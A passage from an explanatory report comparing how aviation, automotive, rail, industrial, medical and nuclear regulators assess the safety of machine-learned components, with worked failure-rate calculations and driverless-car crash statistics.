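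This argument works well at level D, where about 3,000 failure-free hours of representative testing can support the safety target. If a component passes, a reviewer needs to know less about how its developers organised their training data. At level B, the same kind of evidence would take 30 million hours, so testing alone could not replace development assurance. If learned components are used at higher levels, the FAA will probably need more of the process evidence it now considers overemphasised.

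The approaches also differ less in practice than the slogans suggest. EASA requires applicants to measure the performance of the final model as well as the trained one, and Collins had to describe its training process to the FAA. Manufacturers still worry about having to certify the same product twice, and AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, wants regulators to recognise each other's safety findings. A common standard would help, but EASA is concerned about whether the draft will be ready in time for the European rules.

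### The cruise-level adviser

The best-documented American case is a function from Collins Aerospace called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a small neural network instead. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins chose the function as a low-risk trial, and its assurance level is D.

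Collins began with a white paper for the FAA. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it described the network's design, intended use and operating conditions. It also explained how Collins had collected and prepared the training data and chosen the training settings, and which tools it had used. Test results showed that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. They recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to resolve new certification questions for a particular project. The FAA approved the paper, which applies to several technical standard orders, the agency's minimum standards for types of equipment. The network still needed all the assurance that a conventional function at the same level would need.

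The issue paper settles how Collins can show compliance, but it does not authorise anyone to install the equipment. The account comes partly from Collins, where Cofer, one of its three authors, works. Another Collins employee, Ford, gave a similar account in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, and said that the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

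The choice of function made the evidence easier to produce. If the conventional algorithm gives acceptable answers, engineers can check the network against it on millions of inputs without paying anyone to label data. They still need to establish whether the algorithm is right and whether the test inputs resemble real flights. No such algorithm exists for a network that detects runways or pedestrians, so the Collins agreement is a weak precedent for perception.

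### Approvals since, and what is at stake

In 2024, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft carried no AI components. A year later, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied to EASA, and that they expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA has confirmed that it applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA described practical uses that companies were exploring but named no approved product. This does not rule out an approval, since a short policy paper might well omit one.

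Whether aviation already depends on machine learning for something more serious than a cruise recommendation is partly a matter of definition. The FAA credits machine learning with the risk models in ACAS X, the newest standard for systems that warn pilots of a possible collision. But the version for drones that Galibert and colleagues studied consists of tables, and a neural network was only a possible replacement for them. Engineers can use ordinary software methods to check how a program looks up values in the tables, even if a learning algorithm helped to fill them.

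The Collins function poses little risk. A bad recommendation might waste fuel or give the crew a little more work, but the pilot can ignore it and normally needs clearance from air traffic control to change altitude. EASA's limit of level C would allow functions whose failure significantly reduces safety margins or injures people, but not functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

The level required for a given failure also depends on the aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control, because nobody is on board. Manufacturers could therefore use drones to gain experience with networks that steer, well before anyone accepts such a network on an airliner.

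In 2024, the FAA thought common assurance methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years if industry and government concentrated their research on the problem. Before then, it would be useful to approve a level C component that interprets camera images and publish the supporting evidence. Its developers would have to show that their images represent real operation and state how many errors they expect. The aircraft's service record could then disprove those claims.

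## How cars, railways, industry, medicine and nuclear power treat learned components

EASA accepts an estimated failure probability for a trained model but not for conventional software. Practice differs in other fields. American medical regulators have authorised a network that misses about one patient in eight, because a trial had measured its miss rate. Nuclear regulators have long accepted test statistics for conventional protection software but remain cautious about learned components.

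### Hazards without a fault

Car makers rely on two main safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and it sets failure rates for hardware and development rigour for software, much as aviation does. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, every part of an emergency braking system may work as designed, but the network may still fail to recognise a person carrying a mattress. ISO 21448 calls this shortfall a functional insufficiency. Engineers then ask how often the shortfall leads to danger, and do not have to decide whether the network has failed in the way a pump or a program fails.

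The standard classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Engineers test the system in known hazardous scenarios and correct it, and they look for unknown ones through varied testing, including long drives on public roads. A validation target is the amount of testing, in hours, distance or number of scenarios, needed as evidence that the system meets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum injury rate.

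An annex shows how to work back from that criterion:

allowed rate of hazardous behaviour = acceptable rate of harm / (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃).

Here *P*₁ is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it is dangerous, *P*₂ the probability that nobody can then prevent the accident, and *P*₃ the probability that the accident causes the harm in question.

Take a car that sometimes brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and suppose its makers accept one serious injury from this in 100 million hours. If another car is following closely 5% of the time, its driver fails to stop in one such case out of ten, and one collision in 100 causes a serious injury, the allowed rate of false braking is

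10⁻⁸ / (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

That is one false braking in 5,000 hours. About 15,000 hours of testing without a false braking would support this rate at 95% confidence. Testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million hours. The three factors make the test 20,000 times shorter, so the claim depends heavily on them. In dense traffic, where another car might follow closely half the time, the allowed rate would be ten times lower.

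ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, protective architecture, testing, and the evidence for an assurance argument. It sets no general limit on error rates, so developers have to justify their own.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is also built around an assurance case and has no numerical pass mark. It adds safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the case. Herd and Heinemann explain that a breach of the threshold counts as evidence that the claim is false. Some indicators, such as the numbers of accidents and driver interventions, record harm or trouble that has already occurred. Others, such as the number of objects a network classifies with low confidence, give earlier warning.

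Probability therefore has a recognised but partial role in car safety. According to Herd and colleagues, companies combine figures for selected components with qualitative arguments about the rest of the system, and are not normally required to have complete statistical evidence for the whole.

### The United Nations rules of 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must use a safety case to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk.

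The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One is a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. The other is a global technical regulation, which must go through each country's own rule-making before it takes effect there, according to the law firm Sidley (2026).

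According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and a safety case for the entire driving task. The manufacturer must also monitor and report on its vehicles after deployment. Statistics can support the safety case, but the manufacturer still has to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. The FIA, the international motoring federation, described the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework and warned against reading them as definitive validation of the technology.

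### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A pedestrian detector that finds 95% of people in a test may have met 10,000 people or only 20. Subjective logic, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence, keeps that difference visible. If the detector finds *r* people and misses *s*, then

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

The three add up to 1. *W* controls how quickly evidence reduces the uncertainty, and is usually 2 for a yes-or-no question. A base rate *a* states how likely success seemed before any evidence, and the expected detection rate is belief + *a* × uncertainty. With *a* = 0.5, three invented sets of results give:

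| Conditions | Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, by day | 9,500 | 500 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.0002 | 95% |
| Rain, at night | 19 | 1 | 0.864 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 91% |
| Snow, at night | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

For plain test counts, this is ordinary Bayesian statistics in another notation, since each row corresponds to a probability distribution over the detection rate. The notation is more useful when engineers want to add a judgement that they cannot derive from the counts. From the tests of their traffic-cone detector, Herd and Heinemann obtained a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. They deliberately added uncertainty because they did not know how good the dataset was.

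How much uncertainty to add is a matter of opinion, and it affects the expected detection rate. If engineers raised the uncertainty to 0.2 and shrank the other two values in proportion, the rate would fall from 95.6% to 86.5%. With a base rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would fall only to 94.5%. A reviewer can at least see and challenge both the uncertainty and the base rate.

Herd and colleagues give their road-scene detector a separate estimate of belief, disbelief and uncertainty for each combination of conditions, and assume that the failure probability is roughly constant within each combination. Rain or no rain, strong or light wind, and day or night make eight combinations. Ten such pairs would make 1,024, and many of these would contain hardly any pedestrians. Herd and colleagues want to collect further evidence in shadow mode, in which a component processes real camera images while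 the car is being driven but has no control over it.

The uncertainty figure is also reliable only if engineers count successes correctly. With one pedestrian, it is 0.67. If engineers filmed that person in 100 successive images and counted each image as a separate success, it would drop to 0.02.

### Driverless miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, a distance that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover in 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

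Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has almost reached the first figure. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. The company compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
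| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the company's published reductions. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on those counts that treats the human rate as exact. They suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation for the reductions.

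Kalra and Paddock's warning still applies to deaths. At the 2013 human rate they used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have a 5.2% chance of recording none. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers. With one death, the upper limit on the fleet's rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

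The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human crash rates. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match, but nobody has a good interval for that correction. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its record look slightly worse against human drivers.

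Local differences have a larger effect on Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but its estimate of the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmarks differ. The comparison excludes freeways, includes little or no driving in snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers.

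The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers. The same Poisson calculation gives an interval of 59% to 75% for this reduction, but it doesn't allow for mistakes in judging the reports.

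IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven few miles there. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't have to publish their mileage.

Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports in the United States. This can show that a relatively small share of a fleet's crashes happen at junctions. But two fleets with the same mix could differ tenfold in how often they crash, so the method cannot show that either is safe.

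All these figures describe whole vehicles. If a camera network misses a cyclist whom another sensor detects, no crash occurs and the crash record does not show the miss. Most of the totals also combine many software versions, so they do not give a failure probability for any one frozen model. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Both results depend on braking, speed and planning as well as perception. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and later checks that process against the crash record.

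### Hardware rates and software rigour in industry

Factories and chemical plants commonly follow IEC 61508, which assigns safety functions to one of four safety integrity levels. One column of the table below applies to functions that act at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the other to functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
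|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers use the failure rates of the hardware's parts to calculate whether it meets these figures. For software, the level determines which development and testing techniques they should use. A trained network counts as software, but the 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against that use at levels 2 to 4.

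ISO/IEC TR 5469, the guidance on AI that Ladkin criticised for treating a model as an oracle, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing safety standards. Class II does not fit those standards, but engineers can identify other methods that give enough evidence. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. A separate scale describes how the AI is used, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on safety. A small network with a narrow task might belong in Class II, and its measured error rate could form part of the evidence. The document has no rule for converting that rate into a safety integrity level.

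Ladkin notes that TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, though courts may still treat it as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. ISO and IEC have since worked on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn the guidance into requirements and add worked examples.

### A target for obstacle detection on railways

Railway engineers often start with a tolerable hazard rate. European Union rules set design targets for technical systems of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour where a failure could directly kill many people, and 10⁻⁷ where it could kill a very small number.

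*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to driverless freight trains that use neural networks to detect obstacles. It assigns obstacle detection to safety integrity level 3, which requires a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. It estimates each network's residual error by statistical testing, with an upper confidence limit, and concludes that several detectors combined could meet the target.

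An invented case shows what the combination has to achieve. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 100 hours and stops if any of three detectors reports it. If each detector misses one obstacle in 50, independently of the others, the hazard rate is

0.01 × (1/50)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which just meets the target. If thick fog makes all three miss the same obstacle one time in 1,000, that cause alone adds 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the limit.

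### Sensitivity and specificity in medicine

Doctors judged blood tests and X-rays by their sensitivity and specificity before anyone applied neural networks to them. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Regulators can assess a learned component by the same two measures.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier test of the device on 819 patients. Its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Specialists at an independent reading centre supplied the correct answers, using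 more detailed images than the device received.

The two rates are useful because they don't depend directly on how common the disease is. The meaning of a positive result does. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, the share of positive results that are correct is

(0.1 × 0.872) / (0.1 × 0.872 + 0.9 × 0.093) = 51%.

At 24%, roughly the share in the trial, it is 75%. Sensitivity can also change if a clinic's patients have milder disease or its camera takes poorer pictures.

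The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, asks for overall results with confidence intervals and for results in relevant groups of patients. Its final guidance on predetermined change control plans, reissued in August 2025, lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a model and the tests each new version must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, whereas an aircraft maker would have to take each retrained network through safety assurance again.

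### Protection software in nuclear power

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as temperature or pressure passes a limit. It may have to act only about once a year, and engineers can simulate each of these demands as a separate event. They sample events at random from those the plant might experience, run the software on each, and check whether it orders a shutdown in time. About 46,000 events without a failure support a claim of at most 10⁻⁴ failures per demand at 99% confidence.

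IEC 61226, a nuclear standard, suggests the same 10⁻⁴ as a sensible limit on what developers should claim for a single system containing software, however carefully they built it. Besides a successful test, the British regulator expects a well-run development process and independent checks of the finished product, which can include statistical testing.

This double demand explains much of the difficulty with learned components. Engineers could test a neural network on the same 46,000 simulated events as any other program, so the statistics would be no harder. But they lack an analysis that shows why the network should behave well on events nobody simulated.

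In 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Under these principles, the evidence needed depends on how much harm an AI failure could cause and how much autonomy the AI has. The paper allows for AI that helps staff plan maintenance, for example, while a network that could prevent a shutdown would face the strictest scrutiny. The regulators did not propose an acceptable error rate for such a network.

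### Why the fields differ

The same failure probability can be excellent in one field and inadequate in another because components act at different rates. A protection system that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 will fail about once in 10,000 years. A car's camera network that processes ten images a second and misjudges one in 10,000 will make more than three errors an hour. Car makers therefore need to know which errors persist long enough to matter.

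The severity of a failure affects how much uncertainty regulators will tolerate in its estimated rate. If IDx-DR's true sensitivity is 82% instead of 87%, about five more people in every 100 with the disease receive a false all-clear. That is serious, but later examinations may catch many of these cases in time, and some of these people might not have been examined without the device. If a similar error were made for a reactor or an airliner, many people could die before anyone discovered it.

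Engineers also need to know the right answer before they can count errors. Specialists can grade a photograph of an eye, and a simulator can calculate when a reactor has to shut down. People can label stored road scenes, but not every scene a fleet encounters. Railway engineers may have to stage obstacles because real ones are rare.

These differences can be as large within a field as between fields. An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose about every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If a network in the pump made errors as often as IDx-DR misses the disease in patients who have it, the pump would give about 37 wrong doses a day. A large overdose can kill within hours.
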